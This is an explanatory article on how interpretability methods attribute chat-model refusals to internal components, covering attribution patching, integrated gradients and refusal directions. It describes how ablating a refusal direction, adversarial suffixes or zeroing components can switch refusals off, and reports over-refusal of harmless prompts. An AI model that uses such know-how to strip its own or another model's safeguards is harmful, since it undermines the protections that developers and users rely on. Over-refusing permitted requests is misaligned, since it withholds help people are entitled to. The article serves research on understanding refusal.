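# Linear Attribution Methods and Refusal Decisions in Language Models

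## What would it mean to say which part of a model caused a refusal?

Chat models decline to carry out some requests. Such a refusal usually shows in the first words of the reply ("I'm sorry", "I cannot"). The model computes those words from the request through arithmetic, and anyone who has its weights can record the intermediate numbers, change them and rerun the computation. Researchers can therefore ask which internal parts produced the refusal. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies such questions, has several methods for giving each part a score.

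An attribution is a score for how much a part of the model contributed to an output, such as a refusal. Some attributions come from experiments in which researchers change one part, rerun the model, and measure how the output changes. Others come from the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to every part at once. The gradient predicts the result of each experiment by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the part. This takes far less computation, but it is less clear whether the predictions are right for refusals, because a refusal is close to an either-or decision, and such decisions don't change proportionally.

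### From the request to the first word of the reply

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) includes the template "How can I find the phone number for …?" A safety-trained model will normally refuse if the blank is filled with a private individual, but it answers if the blank is filled with the city library.

In both cases the software around the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a chat template: fixed marker tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Each token then becomes a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions that a layer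 makes at position i as follows (leaving out details such as normalisation):

x̃_i = x_i + Attn(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i (next layer) = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

Attn is the attention layer, made up of separate attention heads that each copy a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions into the current position. MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons that works on one position at a time. The two versions of the phone question differ only in the tokens that name the target, and the reply starts at the end of the prompt, so attention heads must carry whatever triggers the refusal from those tokens to the end. MLP layers can transform this information along the way but cannot move it between positions.

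After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Because of the softmax, the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of a token that opens a refusal is 2 higher than that of a token that opens an answer, the refusal token is about 7.4 times as likely.

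### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to behave like an assistant, which includes refusing some requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three methods for the second stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In the reasoning-augmented version, the examples also include reasoning about whether the request is safe. In preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected.

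Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 65.5% of the harmful prompts in a test set called StrongREJECT. That share fell to 34.3% with supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% with preference optimisation. After preference optimisation, the model still answered 21.8% of the prompts in a second set, which were adversarial. An adversarial prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak.

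Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. For *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that use similar words to harmful ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. (In a partial refusal, the model might decline to discuss killing time at the airport and then suggest ways to do it.) Röttger and colleagues put this down to oversensitivity to particular words. A part of a model that helps cause refusals may therefore respond to the word "kill" rather than to harm.

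### Components, directions and features

A component is any part of the network whose output researchers can measure and replace, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Its output at one position in one run is an activation. Refusal may depend on a direction in the residual stream, which is a particular combination of many numbers, rather than on a single head or neuron.

The best-known example is the refusal direction. To compute it, Arditi and colleagues average a model's activations over harmful instructions, average them again over harmless ones, and subtract:

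r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They do this at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then keep the vector that works best in validation tests. In 13 open chat models, intervening on that vector's direction turned refusal off or on. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.

Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, which differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Son and colleagues instead subtract a minimally edited control on the same topic from each refused prompt, so the resulting direction should contain less of the irrelevant difference.

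Other directions come from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, smaller network that learns to compress and rebuild the first network's activations while most of its own units stay at zero. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) writes the rebuilt activation as ĥ = W_dec f(W_enc h). The matrix W_enc turns the activation h into unit values, f keeps most of them inactive, and W_dec turns the remaining values back into an activation. Each unit corresponds to a direction, and researchers call the unit a feature if they can interpret it, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

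Feature labels can mislead. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports several features that look like expressions of caution, which fits a role in refusal. But it considers what a feature seems to mean only after establishing by intervention that the feature affects refusal.

### One number and a comparison

Each method explains one number, the refusal measure m, rather than the refusal itself. A common choice for m is the difference between two output logits, one for a token that begins a refusal and one for a token that begins an answer. Another option is a judge's score for the whole reply. Gradient methods need m to vary smoothly, so they can't use a label that is 1 if the reply contains a stock refusal phrase and 0 otherwise.

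Each method also explains that number relative to a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with a case in which the cause is absent. For an image classifier, they suggest using a black image as the baseline. Requests have no obvious equivalent, so studies of refusal often use a closely matched harmless request.

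The choice of twin prompt determines which components the method can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing them reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that represent that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

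The same goes for refusals. XSTest pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". Both contain "kill", so a component that responds to the word alone tends to cancel out when the two prompts are compared. With the phone question, a head that only detects a request for contact details will score near zero, even if the model could not have refused without it. Asking which part caused a refusal therefore means asking which part accounts for the difference in m between two particular prompts.

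To build closely matched prompts, Son and colleagues started from 600 candidate pairs, filtered them by rule and with a language-model judge, and wrote a minimally edited control for every prompt. They then kept only the sets on which all six of their models refused and answered as intended, which left 213 sets. This last filter makes comparisons cleaner, but it also removes borderline prompts on which models disagree, so results from such a dataset concern clear-cut refusals.

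### Four ways to score a component

Let a be a component's activation in the run being studied, such as the refused phone request, and let a' be a comparison value for the same activation. The function m(a) gives the refusal measure as that one activation varies, with the prompt and everything earlier in the network held fixed and everything later recomputed. All four methods fit this notation, which is close to that in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026).

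Activation patching is the direct experiment. Run the harmless twin and store a'. Run the refused request, overwrite a with a' when the computation reaches that component, let the later layers proceed from there, and read off the refusal measure. The score is

m(a') − m(a)

If m is high when the model refuses, a large negative score means that the component was supporting the refusal. Copying activations from the complying run into the refusing run, as here, is called noising. Denoising copies them from the refusing run into the complying one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads is enough for a refusal, overwriting one in the refusing run changes nothing, but restoring one in the complying run produces the refusal.

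Ablation uses the same formula but needs no twin. The comparison value a' is something neutral: zero, or the component's average over a dataset. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract only the part of the activation that lies along it:

a' = a − (r̂ · a) r̂

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length one. To ablate an SAE feature they set its unit to zero and rebuild the activation without it.

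The problem with a "neutral" value is that the network may never produce it in ordinary use. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models (models that score replies during training), treats zero ablation as outside the normal range of activations by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since there is nothing special about zero. Both ablation and noising can also trigger self-repair, in which other components make up for the missing one and make it look less important than it is.

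Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate:

∇m(a) · (a' − a)

The gradient ∇m(a) lists how fast m changes per unit change in each entry of a. Multiplying each of these slopes by the planned change in its entry and adding the products gives the effect that patching would have if m were linear. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of an unfinished project at Anthropic, introduced the method under that name, though *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying approximation to work from 2016 and 2017. Nanda presented it as a way to generate hypotheses to test with more rigorous methods. In trials on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, and bad for the whole residual stream.

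Integrated gradients keeps the idea of a slope but measures it at many points between a and a':

(a' − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a + α(a' − a)) dα

In practice the integral is an average over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for a network's inputs, such as pixels or word vectors. They proved that the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, a property they call completeness.

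When only one component changes and everything else is fixed, completeness means that the exact integral equals m(a') − m(a), the same number activation patching gives. Researchers usually want scores for many components from one set of gradients, so they move the inputs or a whole layer along the path and divide the total change among the components. A component's share may differ from the effect of patching it alone. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) does this for refusal, using a path from an unsteered model to a steered one in 10 steps of increasing steering strength.

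### Why researchers use gradients at all

A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. A backward pass computes the gradient of a single output number with respect to every activation in the network, and costs about as much as two forward passes. For N components and one pair of prompts, the bill looks like this:

| Method | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | ∇m(a) · (a' − a) | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass for all N |
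| Integrated gradients, S steps | The same, with the gradient averaged along the path | About S forward and S backward passes if all components share one path; about N times as many if each has its own |
| Activation patching | m(a') − m(a), recomputed | 2 forward passes to start, then N more |
| Ablation | m(a') − m(a), with a' neutral | 1 forward pass to start, then N more (averages need extra runs) |

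N gets large quickly. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, so Nanda puts the speed-up at roughly 30,000 times. For single neurons, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion activations in one 1,024-token prompt to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. For refusal, Cheng and colleagues score 195,865 connections between components in Qwen 3 8B. These counts must then be multiplied by the number of prompt pairs in the dataset.

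Integrated gradients has the same problem if each component gets its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

The usual compromise is to screen with gradients and then check the highest-scoring components. Nguyen and colleagues use this approach on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They identify influential layers, run attribution patching on the components inside them, and then measure the MLP layers and the five top-scoring attention heads exactly.

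Exact measurement corrects the error when the gradient exaggerates a component's importance, but an important component that the gradient misses is screened out and never measured exactly. Measuring every component would catch these omissions, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that it would also require the full computation that screening was meant to avoid. They add that the components with the largest estimates are not necessarily those with the largest errors.

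### What people want to conclude

The most common safety claim based on attribution scores is that a certain component causes refusal. Nguyen and colleagues cite papers that trace safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, that assign over 90% of the causal effect to 5% of neurons, and that bypass a model's safeguards through a single neuron. Arditi and colleagues call their direction "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. A developer could use such findings to decide what to monitor or reinforce, and an attacker could use them to decide what to remove. But "causes" can mean that a component is necessary for refusal or that it is sufficient, and an ablation that stops refusals is evidence only that the component is necessary.

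A second kind of claim is that a jailbreak worked because it suppressed a particular feature. Arditi and colleagues make a similar claim about adversarial suffixes, strings of text appended to a request, which they find suppress the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) hypothesises that certain jailbreaks push the residual stream into regions where the refusal direction is weak, whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. The way to test such a claim is to restore the feature during the jailbroken run and see whether the refusal returns. Observing a drop in the feature is not enough, because a jailbreak changes a great many activations at once and most of them may be side effects.

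The most ambitious claim is that nothing else matters. Researchers make a version of it when they present a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. They test it by replacing everything outside the circuit and computing its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the refusal measure after replacing every component. A value near 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour on the prompts tested. The circuit may not be the smallest one that does so, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim it is. Scores for single components cannot replace this test because components interact, and Zhang and colleagues warn that even accurate individual scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit. A false zero also does more damage to a claim about a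 circuit than to the other claims, because a component where the slope happens to be flat gets a gradient score of zero and is wrongly counted among the parts that play no role in refusal.

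## Why can four methods give four answers about the same refusal?

An important component can get a gradient score near zero because the slope is flat, either at the model's output or further inside. A better refusal measure removes the flatness at the output, but no refusal measure helps when it is further inside. Both cases can be shown in networks small enough to work out by hand.

### A saturated output

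Suppose three signals push a model towards refusing. They add 6, 3 and 1 to a refusal logit z, and a constant bias takes off 5:

z = 6 + 3 + 1 − 5 = 5

Think of z as the logit of a refusal token minus the logit of an answer token. If the model has only those two options, the softmax simplifies to the sigmoid function, and the probability of refusing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.993

The decision switches at z = 0, where p is 0.5.

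With p as the refusal measure, the relevant slope is that of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which is only about 0.0066 at z = 5. Gradient times activation multiplies this slope by the size of each signal, which is the same as attribution patching with zero as the comparison value. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline with all three signals at zero. Ablation removes one signal and recomputes p.

| Signal | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Drop in p after removal | Decision after removal |
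|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.592 | 0.724 | Complies (p = 0.27) |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.296 | 0.113 | Refuses (p = 0.88) |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.099 | 0.011 | Refuses (p = 0.98) |

For the 6-point signal, the gradient estimate is 18 times too small, because removing the signal takes z from 5 to −1, through the steep part of the curve, while the gradient measures only the slope at 5. Removing the 1-point signal only takes z to 4, and the estimate is 1.7 times too small. Both methods rank the signals in the same order, but the largest signal is 6 times as important as the smallest according to the gradient and 64 times as important according to removal.

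Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores add up to 0.987, the whole difference in p between having all three signals and having none. The removal scores add up to 0.848. They don't have to add up to any set value, because each score measures the effect of removing one signal while the other two stay in place.

Gradient scores can even rank components in the wrong order when compared across prompts. If a borderline request has z = 0.5 and one component contributes 1 to it, that component's gradient score is 0.235. This is about six times the score of the 6-point signal, although removing the component lowers p by only 0.245. An average of such scores over a dataset therefore mostly reflects the borderline prompts.

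These disagreements disappear if the measure is z rather than p. Because z is a sum, its slope is the same everywhere, and gradients, integrated gradients and removal all give 6, 3 and 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends this switch for its own attribution method, DeepLIFT. In its example, two inputs feed a sigmoid. When the inputs are 50 and 0, the first gets a score of 0.5. When both are 100, its score falls to 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled, because the output was already near its maximum and two inputs now share the credit.

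Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about patching, where a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They trust the logit difference more than any other measure, but advise checking the individual logits too, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to make its possible answers more equally likely. In a refusing run, that would shrink z and could be mistaken for an effect on refusal.

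Some studies of refusal already measure it this way. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses the log-odds of refusal-related tokens against all other tokens at the first step of the reply. It reports this score alongside the plain refusal rate because the rate doesn't show small shifts in the tendency to refuse. In the three-signal example, the log-odds of p is exactly z.

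### The decision margin

The logit scores are exact, but they don't show which removal would make the model comply. That depends on the decision margin, the distance between z and the switching point. The margin here is 5, so removing the 6-point signal makes the model comply, but removing the 3-point and 1-point signals together does not, since they contribute only 4.

Changing the bias can change which removals flip the decision, even though the signals still contribute 6, 3 and 1. With a bias of −3, z is 7 and no single removal flips the decision. With a bias of −8, z is 2, and removing either the 6-point or the 3-point signal flips it. A list of top contributors therefore shows how much evidence each component supplied for a refusal, but not whether the refusal depended on that component.

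A yes-or-no measure has the opposite defect. With a bias of −5, it gives all the credit to the 6-point signal and none to the 3-point signal, even though removing the 3-point signal cuts the margin from 5 to 2 and makes the refusal much easier to overturn. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that discrete measures can hide real contributors, or make one contributor among many look like the only one because it happened to push the result past the threshold. They recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and consider discrete ones well suited to confirming a hypothesis.

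Rescaling the scores doesn't show the margin either. The *reward-lens* library divides each patching effect by the difference between the two runs, so a score of 1.0 means the patch removed the whole difference. In the three-signal example, that difference is 10, from −5 to 5. The largest signal scores 0.6, which is enough to flip the decision.

A real model can begin a refusal in many ways. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) define the margin as the highest logit among tokens that open refusals (such as "Unfortunately") minus the highest among tokens that open compliant answers (such as "Sure"). Their algorithm instead averages the logits in each set, which would give a different number whenever one token dominates. They acknowledge that this margin depends on how a reply begins. A model that had learned only to open its replies like refusals would score well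 on it.

### Saturation inside the network

In the other example, two harm detectors a and b feed a component r, which can't go above 1:

r = min(1, a + b)

The refusal measure is m = 10r − 5. On a harmful prompt both detectors are at 1, so r = 1 and m = 5. On its harmless twin both are at 0, so r = 0 and m = −5. The difference in m between the two prompts is 10. How much of that difference is due to a?

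- Attribution patching from the harmful prompt gives 0. The sum a + b is 2, well past the cap, so a small change in a does nothing.
- Attribution patching from the harmless prompt gives 10. There the cap is out of reach, and m rises by 10 for each unit of a.
- Integrated gradients gives 5. As both detectors rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 10 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.
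- Removing a from the harmful run changes nothing, because b alone keeps r at 1.
- Adding a to the harmless run raises m by 10, the full difference.

Every one of these numbers is the same for b. Removing both detectors lowers m by 10.

The zeros remain whichever output measure is used. Removing one detector leaves r at exactly 1, so any measure computed from r, whether a logit, a probability or a judge's score, stays the same. The gradient with respect to a is also 0, because by the chain rule it equals the measure's slope with respect to r times the slope of r with respect to a, which is 0.

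This example predates refusal research. Shrikumar and colleagues begin their DeepLIFT paper with essentially the same network, in which the combined effect of two inputs levels off once their sum passes 1. They use it to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss saturated inputs. An earlier DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), had already criticised gradient methods for giving misleading results where the local gradient is zero. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at a point with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both relative to a reference input. In the two-detector network, r changes by 1 when a + b changes by 2, so the multiplier is ½ and each detector gets 5.

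Integrated gradients came out of the same concern. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, observed that whole networks can saturate, as individual neurons can, and proposed taking gradients at scaled-down copies of the input. Their 2017 paper formalized this concern as an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. The paper shows that plain gradients violate the axiom using f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended the argument from inputs to hidden units, which is the form that matters for components of a language model.

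Early papers disagreed about how common saturation is. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* reports that it was widespread across several networks, including an image classifier and a language model. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on handwritten digits, and concluded that saturation was probably uncommon there. Researchers therefore have to measure saturation for each network and task, including refusal.

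### What each number is an answer to

The two detectors form an OR gate, since either one is enough for a refusal. Other refusals need two things at once. A model might refuse a phone-number request only if it detects both a request for contact details and a private individual. This is an AND gate, such as r = max(0, a + b − 1). If the detectors add up, r = (a + b)/2. All three versions have m = 5 on the harmful prompt and m = −5 on the harmless one, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs on these two prompts.

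| Number | Question | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, harmful prompt | What if this detector were slightly weaker, scaled up to full removal? | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Remove one detector (noising) | What does the refusal lose without it? | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Remove both | What does it lose without the pair? | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Gradient estimate, harmless prompt | What if this detector were slightly active, scaled up to full strength? | +10 | 0 | +5 |
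| Add one detector (denoising) | What does it bring about alone? | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Integrated gradients | What is its share if both detectors rise together? | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gradient estimates in this table exactly match the corresponding single-detector experiments. The zero in the OR column correctly predicts that removing one detector will do nothing, but it doesn't mean that the detector plays no part in refusals. In the three-signal example, by contrast, the gradient of p mispredicted the experiment. Replacing gradients with exact patching corrects that error but still gives zero for the OR gate.

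Integrated gradients gives 5 in every column. It avoids the false zero, but its scores don't show whether removing a detector would eliminate the refusal or leave it unchanged.

Noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, and together they distinguish the three. Each OR detector is sufficient but not necessary, and each AND detector is necessary but not sufficient. A non-zero score alone doesn't establish either property. In the first example, removing the 3-point signal lowers z, but the model still refuses without it, and the signal alone would not make it refuse.

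The component r passes both tests in all three networks because everything goes through it. The tests therefore show that r is a bottleneck, but they don't show what detects harm upstream. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when researchers copy a late component into another run, its value already reflects everything earlier in the run it came from. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues could likewise be "both necessary and sufficient" however the detectors feeding it are arranged.

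The choice of harmless twin also matters when an output requires two features together. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the function x₁x₂, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is 0. For the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each variable ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). They call this disagreement without error, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked. Comparing the phone request with its library twin resembles using the (1, 0) baseline, since both prompts ask for contact details.

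Researchers sometimes disagree about which answer is right. One example is min(x₁, x₂) with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the limiting input along the whole path. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading, since both inputs are relevant, and they added a rule to DeepLIFT that splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The choice is less subjective for a safety claim, because setting either input to zero brings the output to zero, so anyone asking what the refusal depends on should list both.

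### OR gates outside toy networks

Philosophers of causation have long known the OR case. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so if we tested by removing one rock at a time, we would conclude that neither broke it. This is usually called overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes as covering causes that aren't necessary for the effects they contribute to. Self-repair in language models resembles a related case, preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's matters only if she misses.

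Removing components in combination would expose an OR gate, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads make 719,400 pairs and many more triples. Mueller instead recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it isn't. He also rejects the view that missing a few components is acceptable, because if models encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, the omissions will fall mostly on those.

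Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested circuit-finding methods on a one-layer transformer with a built-in OR gate between two heads. With noising, a gradient-based method found neither head. Two methods that need more compute found one of the two, and which one they found depended on the search order or the starting values. With denoising, all three methods found both heads. With an AND gate, the results for noising and denoising were swapped.

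Half an OR gate can still look like a complete explanation. In the two-detector network, a circuit that contains a and r but not b has m = 5 on the harmful prompt, which is a faithfulness of exactly 1. Remove detector a from the full model, however, and it goes on refusing. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from completeness, by which they mean that taking the circuit out of the model should destroy the behaviour. (This is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.)

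They also looked for gates in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. They labelled a connection OR if denoising found it and noising missed it. Removing one such connection had little effect on the output, but this is weak evidence because the labelling rule nearly guarantees that result. Stronger evidence is that OR gates almost always combined heads that earlier research had assigned the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions.

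It is harder to say whether refusals in real models depend on OR gates. Eswar and colleagues used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer), to find weights that favour compliance over refusal in four chat models. They then set the top-ranked weights to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of hate-related prompts rose from 49% to over 80% with either method, while zeroing random weights in the same layers had far less effect. Yet the weights selected by the two methods overlapped by only 3 to 6%. Although the experiment removes weights, it turns a model that often complies into one that refuses, so it tests sufficiency for refusal. Eswar and colleagues explicitly make no claim of necessity.

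They conclude that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace". The result is equally compatible with effects that simply add up. Suppose a model complies with z = −4, and ten components each contribute −1. Removing any five brings z to 1, and the model refuses. Two sets of five with no member in common both work, although each component contributes its full −1 and nothing is saturated. Mueller suspects that multiple causes in a neural network usually add up rather than duplicate each other, and as of 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Zeroing both selections at once would help distinguish the two explanations. If the effects add up, the margin should move about twice as far as with one selection; if they saturate, it should hardly move any further.

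## Does refusal behave like a threshold?

The worked examples assumed that a refusal signal z rises smoothly and that the model switches from complying to refusing at z = 0. Measurements on real models mostly support the smooth signal. The switch is harder to check because most published curves average over many prompts. These curves show refusal rising gradually, but an average can do that even if the model switches abruptly on every prompt.

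### Where the switch happens

The last step in producing a word is the choice of a token. If the software always picks the most likely token, the first word of the reply changes exactly where two logits cross, however smoothly they got there. If it samples instead, the model refuses with some probability. Sampling has a setting called temperature, T, which divides the logits before the softmax. With only two options, that gives

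p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

At a sampling temperature of T = 1, z has to rise by about 4.4 to take p from 10% to 90%. At T = 0.7 it has to rise by only about 3.1, and as T approaches zero the curve becomes a step. Some of the sharpness of refusal therefore comes from the temperature rather than the network.

A single prompt can therefore also have a refusal rate. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and removed the answer options so that the model had to answer in its own words. They sampled 10 replies to each question from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, then grouped the questions by whether the model refused never, one to five times, or six to ten times. An experiment with one reply per prompt would record each question in the middle group as a refusal or an answer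 by chance.

The groups also differ in their activations inside the model. At layer 11 of Llama, Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's activation and the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It averaged about 0.03 for benign prompts, 0.11 to 0.12 for questions that Llama usually refused, and 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts. The average for questions that Llama occasionally refused was between the averages for those it never refused and those it usually refused. Qwen3-8B showed the same order, but the differences were small and noisy. Because these are group averages, each individual prompt could still sit at either a high or a low level.

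The same experiments tracked how the model's prediction formed across layers, using a tuned lens, which is trained to convert an intermediate layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. For the open-ended questions, the predicted probability of a refusal token rose gradually from about layer 11. When the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the probability of a refusal token stayed near zero. So the network's prediction can change abruptly, but refusal builds up over many layers. This shows only that refusal is gradual across layers. A signal that accumulates over twenty layers could still change suddenly in response to a small change in the prompt.

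### Refusal rates as steering gets stronger

A dose-response experiment applies an intervention at increasing strengths and records how often the model refuses at each one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 refusal directions, each computed from a different kind of request that a model should decline, such as a request for help with a crime or a question too incomplete to answer. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. The WildGuard classifier judged the replies.

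These are the shares of harmless prompts that Gemma-2-9B refused when steered along five of the directions:

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Treating the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

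Refusal saturates by strength 60 for directions based on safety, but is still rising for those based on incomplete requests or on treating the model as human. The harmful prompts are less informative because the model already refused 89 to 97% of them at the lowest strength.

Refusal seems to rise gradually with steering strength rather than jump at a threshold, although the experiment tested only four strengths. The unsteered model supposedly refused 50% of the harmless prompts, yet at strength 10 it refused only 20 to 29%. Either weak steering towards refusal made the model refuse harmless prompts less often, or the 50% doesn't describe these runs. Small differences between the curves probably mean little, since Joad and colleagues report 88% refusal for the incomplete-request direction at strength 100 in this experiment but 94% in their main results.

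Do these slopes mean that refusal isn't a threshold? Suppose each prompt i switches to refusal at its own strength θ_i. Then

refusal rate at strength α = share of prompts with θ_i ≤ α

If each prompt has its own sharp threshold, the average curve is the cumulative distribution of those thresholds, and its slope reflects how much they vary between prompts. For the crime direction, 44% of the harmless prompts would switch to refusal between strengths 10 and 30, and another 34% between 30 and 60. But the averages would look the same if each prompt's probability of refusal rose gradually. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to sample each prompt repeatedly at closely spaced strengths. The ambiguity disappears only where the refusal rate reaches 100%, because every prompt gets a refusal there and a slightly stronger or weaker push changes nothing.

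Some studies use "threshold" to mean a target that the researchers chose. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered one SAE feature at a time and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on a set of 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this target within the range tested, but refusal could have risen gradually to that point.

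A check on the choice of target suggests that refusal often didn't jump. When Khan and colleagues raised the target from 5 points to 20 in a larger SAE for the same layer, the share of features that never reached it rose from 3% to 30%. So roughly a quarter of the features increased refusal by at least 5 points but never by 20. That would be surprising if each feature flipped most prompts at about the same strength. But their scorer was unreliable at high strengths and may have missed some of the increase.

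### The same request in conversation and with tools

Researchers set the steering strength, so it shows only indirectly how the model's own signal relates to its decision. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) directly compares refusal with an internal signal. Eight open models received the same harmful requests, both in ordinary conversation and with access to software tools that could carry out the request. All eight refused less with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 94% to 78% in Gemma-4-12B.

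Rodríguez and colleagues measured the internal signal by projecting the activation just before the reply onto a harm direction, which they computed much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction. When the models could use tools, the probability of refusal was approximately a step function of this projection. In conversation, it was comparatively flat because the models refused most requests regardless of the projection. For five of the eight models, every harmful request tested had a projection above the estimated point of 50% refusal in conversation.

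A threshold curve looks flat if all the data come from its upper end, so the flat curve in conversation doesn't have to mean that refusal there is insensitive to harm. The step in the tool setting comes from comparing different requests, which may differ in more than their projection. It is still the best evidence among these studies for threshold-like behaviour, because the horizontal axis is a signal inside the model.

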